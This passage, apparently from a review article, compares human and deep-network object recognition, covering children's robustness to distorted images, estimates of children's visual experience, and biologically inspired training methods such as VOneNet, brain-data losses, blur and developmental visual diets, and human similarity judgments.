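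These results do not show that newer models are becoming more humanlike in general. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), another of the replies, reports that the mismatch between human and network strategies grows as networks become larger and more accurate. The title of *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of 45 models on visual grouping tasks, suggests a similar trend. A model can learn to use the arrangement of parts while also using cues that people ignore.

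The experiments on "above" and "below" are also still relevant. To tell a wolf from an elephant, a model must be somewhat sensitive to where the parts are, but it could learn each animal's typical outline without representing any relation that it could apply to a new object. Hummel and Stankiewicz's line figures test whether a model represents such relations, and the networks that failed on them date from 2021 or earlier. In January 2026, Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* still cited this failure as evidence that networks track parts instead of relations. Testing DINOv2 and SigLIP on the same figures would show whether that is still true of newer networks.

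## Robustness in children and the amount of visual experience it takes

Most of the models that match people on distorted images were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. Human robustness might also come from large amounts of visual experience, since an adult has spent decades looking at things, often in poor light or through rain. If so, a five-year-old should be much less robust than an adult. If robustness instead comes mainly from how the visual system processes its input, it should already be high in early childhood.

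Age is an imperfect measure of visual experience, because the brain also matures as children grow. Robustness at age five would be evidence against experience as the explanation only if five-year-olds have seen much less than networks need to become robust. Researchers therefore need both children's robustness scores and an estimate of how much children have seen.

### The sixteen-category task in schools

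Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, along with 9 adults, in 23,474 trials. They used the standard sixteen-category trial but showed each picture for 300 ms instead of 200 ms, and the children answered by pointing to an icon on a laminated sheet, with no time limit. To keep the youngest interested, the team presented the task as training for a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide, and let children stop after any block of 20 pictures. One group of children saw images with salt-and-pepper noise, another saw eidolons, and a third saw cue-conflict hybrids.

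Here are the accuracies in percent. The first column averages the undistorted pictures from the noise and eidolon experiments.

| Observer | Undistorted | Strongest noise | Strongest eidolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 4–6 | 73.9 | 30.6 | 29.3 |
| Age 7–9 | 91.1 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Age 13–15 | 95.3 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Adults | 97.3 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| ResNeXt, 1.3 million images | 98.8 | 7.5 | 26.3 |
| BiT-M, 14 million images | 99.4 | 58.8 | 17.5 |
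| SWAG, 3.6 billion images | 100 | 76.3 | 22.5 |

The youngest children made many mistakes even on undistorted pictures, but mostly in certain categories. They recognized only 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on airplanes. Huber and colleagues therefore also divided each group's accuracy on distorted pictures by its accuracy on undistorted ones. They concluded that robustness, by this measure, is essentially in place by the age of five.

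Children seem to develop tolerance of moderate noise early, but their tolerance of severe distortion keeps improving with age. With 20% of the pixels replaced by noise, the youngest children kept 82% of their accuracy on undistorted images and adults kept 75%. At the strongest noise, the youngest kept 43% and adults 55%, and on the strongest eidolons the figures were 38% and 55%. Small differences mean little, because each experiment had only three adults and the youngest children in the noise experiment completed an average of 63 of the 320 pictures.

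The comparison with ImageNet-trained networks is clearer. At the strongest noise level, ResNeXt's accuracy was close to chance, while 4- to 6-year-olds still recognized almost a third of the pictures. On the strongest eidolons, even SWAG did no better than the youngest children, although each model's score has a margin of error of about 9 points. The team used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments, which gives people a slight advantage.

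Children's errors also resembled those of adults. Error consistency (κ) on distorted pictures averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and models. Shape bias was 88% at ages 4 to 6 and 97% in adults, while the highest for any model was 57%. Huber and colleagues found no sign that strategy changes with age, though the share of texture answers fell from 12% to 3%.

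### How many images a five-year-old has seen

The number of images N that a child has seen is the waking time T multiplied by the rate r at which new images arrive:

N = T × r

For a five-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day, T is 5 × 365 × 12 × 3,600, or about 79 million seconds. The rate is much less certain. The eyes hold still for a fraction of a second, then jump to a new spot, and each pause is called a fixation. Children of this age make about 2.56 fixations a second when they look at a picture. Counting every fixation as a new image gives the highest estimate:

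| A new image arrives | Images by age five |
|---|---|
| Every minute | 1.3 million |
| Every 8 seconds | 10 million |
| Every second | 79 million |
| At every fixation | 200 million |

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) give higher totals, from 4.2 million to 254 million. Their waking time averages 14.7 hours a day from birth, although they put the average for the first year at 11.5 hours. They describe their lowest total as one image a minute, but it is the number of fixations divided by 60, which is one image about every 23 seconds. These discrepancies are small compared with the 150-fold range in the table.

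The number of images a network has seen is also ambiguous, because training usually repeats the same images many times. The last column below is the average accuracy on the two stronger levels of each distortion. The youngest children scored 43% on this measure and adults 67%.

| Model | Different images | Images including repeats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 115 million | 28% |
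| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | 51% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | 49% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 66% |

No five-year-old has seen as many images as SWSL or SWAG processed in training, even if every fixation counts as an image. Huber and colleagues estimate that the 13- to 15-year-olds, who are about as robust as SWAG, had seen at most 779 million images, roughly a ninth of SWAG's total.

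BiT-M is harder to reconcile with the claim that children need less data. It was more robust than the youngest children after training on 14 million different images, not many more than a five-year-old sees at one every 8 seconds. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that, if repeats do not count, BiT-M is about as data-efficient as a child of six or seven. They compared children only with CNNs, but in the 2021 comparison a vision transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded the adult average, so networks do not need billions of images to be robust either.

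Estimates of how many images a child has seen depend heavily on whether successive views count as different images, since a toddler may look at the same cup for a minute. In *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) searched for common objects in more than 3 million frames of head-camera video from 31 young children. A few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated what the children saw. A child therefore sees a much smaller variety of objects than the number of images suggests, which makes children look more data-efficient.

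Repeated views of one object, which unrelated photographs from the web do not provide, may be especially useful. When a cup turns, nearly every pixel in its image changes, but it is still the same cup. A learner that looks for features that change slowly could learn, without any labels, which views show the same object.

Counting every fixation assumes that a child fully processes each one, and infants probably don't. *Slow vision as a developmental feature* measured brain activity in 160 infants and found that infants categorize objects seven times more slowly than adults at 4 months and three times more slowly at 9 months. Yet leaving out the first year would lower the highest estimate only from 200 million to 160 million.

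Children also choose where to look. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, networks learned to recognize objects across viewpoints from video centred on where toddlers looked during a 12-minute play session. Video centred on adults' gaze worked less well. A child's images may therefore be more useful for learning than the same number of web photographs, a difference that counting images doesn't capture.

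BiT-M and SWSL were about equally robust, although SWSL trained on 67 times as many different images. Counting repeated passes over the same images, SWSL's total was only 2.3 times as large. Huber and colleagues infer that the total matters more than the number of different images, perhaps because random cropping and recolouring make each pass slightly different. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two models that also differ in their labels and design. If repeats count, the most useful comparison is with ResNeXt, whose total of 115 million images falls within the range estimated for a five-year-old. It was still 15 points less robust than the youngest children. Huber and colleagues also suggest that dreams and imagination may give the brain extra training images, in which case the estimates for children are too low.

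None of these counts includes what evolution has built into the visual system. Ayzenberg and Behrmann write in *Development of visual object recognition* that infants show early traces of adult visual abilities within their first year. A child may need fewer images because the brain starts with useful structure, or because it learns more from each image. Experiments on children aged four and older can't separate these explanations because the children have already seen too much.

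### Outlines at 100 milliseconds

Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues tested younger children with briefer displays in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025). Children aged 3 to 5 identified objects shown for as little as 100 ms, with a mask before and after the picture.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, describe an earlier version of the study in more detail. They showed 128 children outlines of objects and asked them to choose between two names. Some outlines were complete, some had distorted contours, and some had parts of the contour deleted. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition at every viewing time. Three-year-olds beat chance at every viewing time with complete outlines, but only at 200 ms with distorted outlines and only at 250 ms with outlines that had deleted parts. With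 only two names to choose from, children could also beat chance while still making many errors.

The models in the 2024 study included a vision transformer, a modern CNN (ConvNeXt), and versions of VOneNet, a network whose first stage is modelled on the brain's first visual area. For each pair of objects, the team fitted a simple classifier to a model's representations of photographs, then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with 5 to 300 training pictures and kept the best result, which favoured the models. Even so, the models mostly matched only the three-year-olds, and only at the shortest viewing times or when parts of the outline were deleted. Recurrent versions of VOneNet generally did better than feedforward ones, and training on pictures with altered textures also helped.

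In the 2025 paper, only models trained on more examples of objects than a child could experience matched the children. According to Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg works, these were the only models that beat the children.

The result agrees with Huber and colleagues' comparison of children with ImageNet-trained networks, but the amount of data may not be the only reason the other models did worse. Most three-year-olds have seen drawings in picture books, while ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP models trained only on photographs were also poor at recognizing drawings. Larger training sets often contain more drawings as well as more objects, so a fairer test would include some drawings in the smaller training sets too.

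### Pictures that young children cannot make out

Robust recognition develops gradually. A two-tone image is a photograph blurred and reduced to pure black and white, so shadows and objects merge into the same patches. Adults often see only blotches until someone shows them the original photograph. After that, they can hardly miss the object. Yoon, Winawer and colleagues (2007) found that preschool children generally could not recognize such images even with the photograph in view.

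*Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (Milne, Lisi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 13 adults and 72 children aged 4 to 12. Participants first tried to name what a two-tone image showed. The image then faded into the original greyscale photograph and back, and they had to touch two features, such as a cowboy's hat and a horse's ear.

All age groups named the photographs equally well, so the youngest knew the objects. Yet 4- to 5-year-olds and 7- to 9-year-olds named fewer two-tone images than adults, and only 10- to 12-year-olds did about as well. After seeing the photograph, adults found features in the two-tone image equally well whether or not they had recognized the image at first. The photograph helped 4- to 5-year-olds much less. When asked to touch a woman's mouth, many of them touched part of an accidental face-like pattern on her forehead,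 matching a local shape and ignoring where a mouth would have to be.

Milne and colleagues also tested three networks trained on ImageNet. The best, a deep CNN called NASNet-Large, named two-tone images about as well as 4- to 5-year-olds, while AlexNet recognized none. The networks did no better on two-tone versions of their own training photographs. But seeing a photograph during training is not much like seeing it a moment before the test, so we can't conclude much from this about whether a network could use the photograph as a hint. We also can't infer from these results how web-trained models would do.

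Other tasks also point to late development. Wakui, Jüttner and colleagues (2013), in *Earlier Development of Analytical than Holistic Object Recognition in Adolescence*, measured how much seeing an object once helps people recognize it later. In 7- to 12-year-olds, they found this benefit for recognition based on an object's parts but not for recognition of the object as a whole. *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* found that older children made better use of the informative details in drawings, even among children who made almost no mistakes with photographs.

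These findings fit with the early robustness that Huber and colleagues reported if children's robustness depends on how difficult the task is. Moderate noise leaves most of an object's contours visible, and choosing from sixteen icons is easier than naming a picture freely. Two-tone images require a viewer to decide which edges belong together, often with the help of prior knowledge. Viewing time may also matter. In *How much can children see and report about their experience*, 5- to 6-year-olds may have reached adult level on scenes shown for 267 ms but seemed to struggle at 133 ms. Huber and colleagues showed images for 300 ms, which may have been long enough to hide a difference between young children and adults.

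Late development does not by itself support the exposure account, because ten-year-olds differ from five-year-olds in more than how much they have seen. Long-range connections in the brain, which may carry prior knowledge back to the early visual areas, also keep developing through the first decade of life.

### Training on what a child sees

A more direct test is to train a network on a child's own visual experience. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained self-supervised networks, mainly vision transformers, on up to 472 hours of video from SAYCam. The video comes from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 31 months. They then tested the networks on nine tasks, mostly by fitting a final layer to labelled examples.

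Networks trained on a single child's video averaged 65% to 70% of the score of the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet. Training on a tenth of ImageNet gave about the same result, while an untrained network reached 19%. Results were similar for all three children. A network trained on 200 hours of head-camera video from adults reached 66%, so the child's point of view gave no clear advantage on these tasks.

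These figures are only indirect evidence about robustness. One of the nine tasks used the 17 sets of distorted and altered images from 2021, but the average also includes recognizing places and marking the outlines of objects. The final layers also needed many labelled pictures, which children do not get. The networks trained on children's video relied more on the background than the ImageNet network did, so they may be worse at recognizing objects in unfamiliar settings.

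The 472 hours of video equal only about 40 days of waking life. A five-year-old has been awake for some 21,900 hours, which is 46 times as long as all the video and 113 times as long as the video from the child with the most. Huber and colleagues cite Orhan's 2021 estimate that self-supervised networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people. This estimate could easily be wrong because it extends a trend so far beyond the available data, but it suggests that more video alone may not be enough.

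Orhan and Lake point out that their networks had other disadvantages. The networks could not touch or hear anything or choose what to look at, and the video was blurry and low-resolution. On the other hand, the training method created altered copies of each frame, and it is unclear whether the brain does anything similar.

Later work has used more and better video. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) found that networks improved with more video but still did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially on visual tasks. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) used a version of BabyView with 863 hours of video from many children, which is only about 4% of the time a five-year-old has spent awake. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much speech from SAYCam, so that networks could learn words from each of the three children's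 recordings. "Robustness" in that title refers to whether the results hold for different children, not to distorted images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2026), Lu, Thorat and colleagues instead make training imitate the way infant vision develops.

Tests that toddlers can do would allow a closer comparison with these networks. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes one in which a child hears the name of one of eight familiar objects and picks it out from a few pictures. The pictures may be photographs, silhouettes, blurred images, simple solid shapes or isolated features. Toddlers recognized silhouettes about as well as photographs and did worse on the other three kinds, so they can already use an object's outline at an age for which researchers have head-camera video.

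## Training networks with constraints taken from biological vision

Most of the comparisons so far used networks that were already trained. A more direct experiment is to change one thing about how a network is built or trained so that it more closely resembles biological vision, retrain the network, and measure whether it becomes more robust. Researchers have done this with the first layer, the loss (the number that training reduces), and the training images. But a gain in robustness does not prove that the resemblance to biology caused it, because each of these changes also has a simpler effect, such as adding noise or removing fine detail, that might help just as much on its own.

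### A fixed model of the first visual area

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, started from a correlation. Across 30 networks, those that better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' V1, the first visual area of the cortex, were also harder to fool with adversarial perturbations (r = 0.85). The team therefore replaced the first block of a ResNet-50 with a model of V1 and called the result a VOneNet. It processes a picture in four steps:

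1. A bank of 512 Gabor filters scans the picture. Each filter responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The team drew these properties from measurements of primate neurons, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the channels imitate "simple cells" by setting negative values to zero. The other half imitate "complex cells" by combining two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the response depends little on the exact position of a stripe.
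3. The model adds random noise to every value.
4. A trained layer compresses the 512 channels, and the rest of the ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in the usual way, classifies the picture.

The noise imitates the variability of real neurons, which respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. The variance of a neuron's response is roughly equal to its mean, so the model uses

response = a + √a · ε

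where a is the activity without noise and ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dapello and colleagues scaled the activity to match what V1 neurons produce in 25 ms, an average of 0.324 spikes. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. It stays on during testing as well as training.

Here are the accuracies in percent. The attacks are adversarial perturbations calculated with full access to the network.

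| Network | Clean pictures | ImageNet-C corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 41.5 | 20.5 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Training on noise and altered textures | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

The paper's main result, an 18-point gain, is an average over corruptions and attacks. The V1 model tripled accuracy under attack but added only 1.2 points on corruptions such as blur and snow. Training on noise and altered textures, a method from Rusak and colleagues, added 13.8 points on corruptions. VOneNet did slightly better on corruptions without its noise.

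The noise accounts for most of VOneNet's gain under adversarial attack, but adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of that gain. VOneNet kept more than half of its gain when it was trained with noise and then attacked with the noise switched off, so its later layers had learned more robust features.

There is little sign that the biological details matter for accuracy on corruptions. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform distributions, instead of those measured in animals, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Removing the filters for the finest stripes made the model less like V1 but raised its accuracy on corruptions by 1.9 points, more than the whole V1 model had added. Referees for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had similar doubts about Dapello and colleagues' *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020). In the published reviews,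 one called the improvement on corruptions marginal, and another suspected that noise and large filters explained the results, rather than anything unique to V1.

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested a simpler design on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their network filtered images with a standard mathematical method, the wavelet transform, and then added ordinary random noise. Under attacks of the usual strength for this dataset, it scored 20.7%, while a network with the V1 model scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing. The two networks had similar accuracy on clean pictures (56.3% and 58.7%, respectively). Without noise, the wavelet network's accuracy under attack fell to almost zero.

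The wavelets in this method are small striped patterns, much like Gabor filters, so the result counts against the measurements from monkeys more than against the general design of V1. It also concerns only adversarial attacks on small networks. Later papers on VOneNets disagree about the details. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the model must match real V1 activity. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the processing before signals reach the cortex and leaves out V1's noise.

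### Adding brain recordings to the loss

Instead of building a model of V1 by hand, researchers can record real neurons and train a network to represent images as those neurons do. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed greyscale photographs to mice on a treadmill and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time, with 5,100 photographs in each experiment. For each pair of photographs i and j, they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). They then trained a network to classify pictures while pulling its own similarities towards those of the mice:

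L = L_task + α Σ [arctanh(S_ij^network) − arctanh(S_ij^brain)]²

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong labels, S is the similarity of a pair, and α sets the weight given to the brain data. Arctanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so a given difference in similarity matters more for pairs that are almost identical. At each training step, the network classifies ordinary training pictures and then processes pairs of photographs that the mice had seen.

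On greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures with the strongest noise, a network trained this way scored about 50%, compared with about 20% for one trained without the extra term. Training with shuffled mouse similarities, or with similarities from another network, also helped, but less. Because neural responses vary so much, Li and colleagues trained a small CNN to predict them and calculated the mouse similarities from its predictions. Similarities calculated directly from the recordings did not produce the same gain.

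Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that these predicted similarities were close to those from comparing the photographs pixel by pixel (r = 0.83). They replaced the brain data with a rule based on pixel similarity. The network should represent two pictures as alike if their pixel similarity is above a threshold, typically 0.8, as opposite if it is below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise.

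Although the mouse recordings may have suggested the rule, applying it does not require them. It worked about as well as the mouse data against random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack, and both methods failed against a third kind. Using the pixel similarities without a threshold helped less. The rule probably works because a slightly noisy photograph is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to the original, so a network that learns to represent near-identical pictures alike will tend to ignore the noise. Attias and colleagues also found that their networks relied more on coarse patterns than ordinary networks did.

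The evidence from monkeys is harder to explain away. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed about 24,000 photographs. They trained a network to classify pictures and, from one of its middle layers, to predict how the neurons would respond. The combined loss was

L = L_labels / σ_c² + L_neurons / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

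L_labels is the classification error and L_neurons is the error in predicting the neurons. Training also adjusts σ_c and σ_n, which balance the two tasks. A larger σ gives its task less weight, and the log terms stop either σ from growing without limit.

The network did better on 9 of 14 corruptions than one trained only on labels, although it had never trained on a corrupted picture. It improved on noise, blur and digital faults but not on weather effects. Training on the same neural data with the responses shuffled between pictures gave no benefit, so the gain did not come merely from having a second task or from random variation in the data.

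Safarani and colleagues also tested whether robustness can be transferred this way. They trained one network on corrupted pictures, recorded its responses to clean pictures, and trained a second network to predict those responses. In most cases, the second network became nearly as robust as the first. Responses to clean pictures can therefore carry information about which features survive distortion.

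Shuffling does not rule out a simpler cause of the kind Attias and colleagues found, because it destroys every link between picture and response, including any tendency of V1 neurons to respond more strongly to coarse patterns. A better control would replace the neurons with simple measurements of each picture that also respond more strongly to coarse patterns.

In 2022, Dapello, Kar and their co-workers studied a later stage of vision, using recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. Networks they trained to match IT activity resisted adversarial attacks better and behaved more like people, but the gains did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings. This seriously limits the method because nobody can record an animal's responses to every kind of object.

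### Training on blurred pictures

People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but nearly all of ImageNet is in focus. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, therefore trained eight CNN architectures in three ways: on clear pictures, on mostly clear pictures with some blur, and on a strong mixture, where no blur and each of four blur levels were equally likely, so four fifths of the pictures were blurred.

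The strong mixture made the networks respond to coarser patterns and raised their shape bias considerably, though not to the human level. Training with blur also made them more robust to most of the 19 corruptions tested, including noise and compression, which they had not been trained on. Both kinds of blur training improved predictions of activity in early visual areas. For example, the strongly blurred networks predicted macaque V1 neurons better than standard networks did, even though the monkeys had seen only clear pictures. Predictions of monkey neurons in two later areas, V4 and IT, did not improve.

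Blur training is already a simple form of data augmentation, so the question is whether its resemblance to human vision matters. Rusak and colleagues trained networks on random noise, which has no biological motive, and this also helped with other corruptions. Noise obscures fine detail and blur removes it, so both could work by making fine detail a less reliable cue. The same explanation fits the VOneNet that improved without its finest filters and the networks of Attias and colleagues. It also fits an earlier finding that blurring the test pictures, without retraining, made CLIP's errors more like people's.

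Babies' vision is blurred at first, which suggests that the order of training images might also matter. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) compared several orders. The network trained on blurred and sharp images together tolerated the widest range of blur and was the most humanlike, while training on blurred images first and sharp ones later brought little benefit. Blur training improved recognition of overall shape slightly or not at all.

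### A visual diet that matures

Lu and colleagues added two other aspects of infant vision, weak sensitivity to contrast and to colour. They combined decades of measurements of how human vision develops from birth to age 25 into a schedule for altering the training pictures, which they call a developmental visual diet (DVD). They cite children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognizing configurations after surgery, as evidence that poor early vision may be useful. That evidence is ambiguous because these children also missed a period of normal sight.

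At each simulated age t, the program changes a training picture in three ways.

**Acuity.** It blurs the picture to match the sharpness of vision at that age. For a picture 100 pixels wide, the blur has a standard deviation of 4 pixels at 20/600 vision and about 0.13 pixels at normal 20/20 vision.

**Colour.** It mixes the colour picture with a greyscale copy:

I_t = (1 − S_t) · I_grey + S_t · I_colour

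S_t is colour sensitivity, which rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

**Contrast.** It splits the picture into waves, from broad to fine, with a Fourier transform. It then deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

T_t = P_max · β · (1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, and C_t is contrast sensitivity, which also rises from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. With β = 0.0001, the threshold for a simulated newborn removes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power.

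The three main versions differ mostly in how fast their simulated vision ages. In DVD-S it ages one month per pass through the training images, so the 300 passes cover 25 years. In DVD-B it ages two months per pass and reaches adult vision halfway through training, while in DVD-P it ages four months per pass and gets there a quarter of the way through. The baseline is the same ResNet-50 trained on normal images, and all tests use normal vision.

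On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, the baseline had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. DVD-P raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S, which Lu and colleagues chose to favour shape over accuracy, reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the range of children and adults. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

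Lu and colleagues call this the strongest reliance on shape reported so far, but the image generators used as classifiers and the CLIP model tested on blurred pictures scored higher. Those models trained on far more images, so the diet's result is still impressive for a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million.

### Contrast, blur and order

The team trained networks on each combination of the three changes to find out which part of the diet mattered. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the full diet. Acuity alone gave 0.41, and acuity with colour gave 0.44. Contrast also contributed most to robustness, while acuity and colour helped mainly with JPEG compression and some kinds of blur. Each of these results comes from a single trained network, but the difference between 0.73 and 0.41 is large.

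This seems to contradict Jang and Tong, who got a strong effect from blur alone. Two differences may explain it. Jang and Tong blurred pictures throughout training, whereas in the diet acuity matures early and contrast sensitivity much later. Lu and colleagues' baseline also already included random blurring and greyscale pictures, so adding more of either may have changed little. They got similar results without the random blur, but only tested this with the full diet.

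The contrast change may also be partly a form of blur. In most photographs, fine waves have far less power than broad ones, so a threshold on power removes mainly fine detail. It still keeps strong, sharp outlines better than ordinary blur would, and Lu and colleagues argue that this is why it favours shape. Contrast development therefore removes detail more selectively than ordinary blur, but it is not clearly a separate cause.

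The diet could also work simply because it varies the training pictures. To test this, the team shuffled the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in time. After about 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled one, in three training runs each. Its shape bias persisted late in training, when it was seeing nearly normal pictures that might be expected to restore a texture bias. This is good evidence that early experience has a lasting effect, at least on shape bias. Yoshihara and colleagues found little benefit from order, but they varied only blur.

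The shuffled-order test measured shape bias, not accuracy on distorted pictures, so varied training pictures could still explain the diet's robustness. At the more severe levels of 16 distortions, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the baseline on noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on faults such as pixelation. Its accuracy on increasingly blurred objects and faces roughly followed that of 20 people. Lu and colleagues did not measure error consistency (κ), so it is unknown whether the network missed the same pictures as people.

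DVD-B also did better than the baseline against adversarial attacks, with 39% accuracy compared with 11% in one test. Adversarially trained networks resisted most of these attacks better than DVD-B, but they did worse on random noise and took 4.6 times as long to train.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

Because a high shape bias does not show that a network uses the overall arrangement of an object, Lu and colleagues added a harder test, IllusionBench. Its 6,874 pictures hide 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene. In such a picture, the buildings of a medieval village might together form a guitar. Each model chose from the ImageNet labels, and the team counted how often its answer matched the hidden shape or the scene:

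| Model | Named the shape | Named the scene |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 baseline | 8.7% | about 60% |
| ResNet-50 trained on altered textures | 14.3% | about 60% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.5% | about 60% |
| ViT-L | 17.1% | about 60% |
| DVD-P | 16.4% | 46.3% |
| DVD-S | 36.2% | 20.1% |

(The paper gives the scene figure of about 60% for the other models as a group.)

The network trained on altered textures rarely found the hidden shape, despite its high shape bias. Its representations grouped the pictures by scene, while those of DVD-S grouped them by shape.

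DVD-S may do well here simply because it ignores fine detail, without representing how parts are arranged. Figures like these often stand out when a person squints, because blur removes the details of the scene and leaves the large shape. Blurring the pictures before giving them to the baseline or CLIP would test this explanation.

Three vision-language models also did worse than DVD-S. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the shape in 21.2% of the pictures, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. The paper says these models had explicit instructions to look for the shape, but the prompt it prints only contains a request for the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that recognized both the village and the guitar could reasonably have named something in the village, so the low scores don't show that the models couldn't find the shape.

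The same objection applies less to the comparison between DVD-S and the baseline, which had the same architecture and could only produce labels. But Lu and colleagues give no human score on this task. People can easily see the hidden shapes, according to the paper, though they might also name the scene if just asked for a label.

### Larger training sets and independent tests

Training on more data has worked better on distorted pictures than most of these methods. In the 2021 comparison, web-scale training improved a ResNet-50 far more than the V1 model did, though the two tests used different distortions. The visual diet is a stronger alternative because it uses no extra pictures, but it has been shown to outperform large models only on shape bias and hidden shapes. On noise, blur and weather, Lu and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures and with adversarial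 training, not with web-trained models.

The two approaches could also be combined by training a network on more images and on altered versions of them, but the largest set used with the diet had 1.5 million images. The diet might add less to web-trained models, because they already have a higher shape bias and are more robust than the baseline.

No other group appears to have repeated the visual-diet experiment. The closest independent study is *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* by Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), who trained self-supervised networks on videos of objects that went from greyscale to colour and from blurred to sharp, with the frames in their natural order. They tested the networks on ten datasets, including corrupted pictures, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, and concluded that staged early vision can help explain robust recognition. This supports the general idea,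 but they did not include contrast, the part of the diet that mattered most in Lu and colleagues' study.

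## Training networks on human similarity judgments

Researchers have also trained networks on people's similarity judgments, which are easier to collect than brain recordings because almost anyone can say which of several objects look or seem alike. This training could make a network better at predicting human judgments, more accurate on out-of-distribution images, or more humanlike in its errors, but none of these effects guarantees the others. For example, a network could learn that people group lizards with dogs and still fail to recognize a blurred lizard.

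### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Picking the chair from a dog, a wolf and a chair implies that the dog and the wolf are the most similar pair. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) explains that psychologists use similarity judgments because they cannot observe a person's mental representations directly.

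A network can do the same task. For pictures i, j and k, the experimenters calculate the similarity S of each pair from the network's representations, then turn the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that a and b are the most similar pair is

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Training then minimizes the average, over n human answers, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the pair that the person chose:

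L = −(1/n) Σ log p(a, b)

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the dog and the wolf and 0 for the other two pairs. The network gives a probability of 0.79 that the dog and the wolf are the most similar pair. The loss is 0.24 if the person picked the chair as the odd one out and 2.24 if they picked the wolf. Training will adjust the similarities much more in the second case.

Each THINGS trial shows three randomly selected pictures, so they are usually of unrelated things. The answers therefore contain a lot of information about broad groups such as animals and tools, but little about how a terrier differs from a poodle.

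### A better match with people can make a worse classifier

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, left the networks themselves unchanged and used this loss to fit a linear transform, which replaces each representation x with Wx + b. They then measured few-shot learning, in which a simple classifier has to learn new categories from a few labelled pictures, here five per category. These are the results for a large CLIP model, in percent:

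| | Original | Fitted to human choices only | Local structure preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on the odd one out | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Few-shot accuracy, average of six tests | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |

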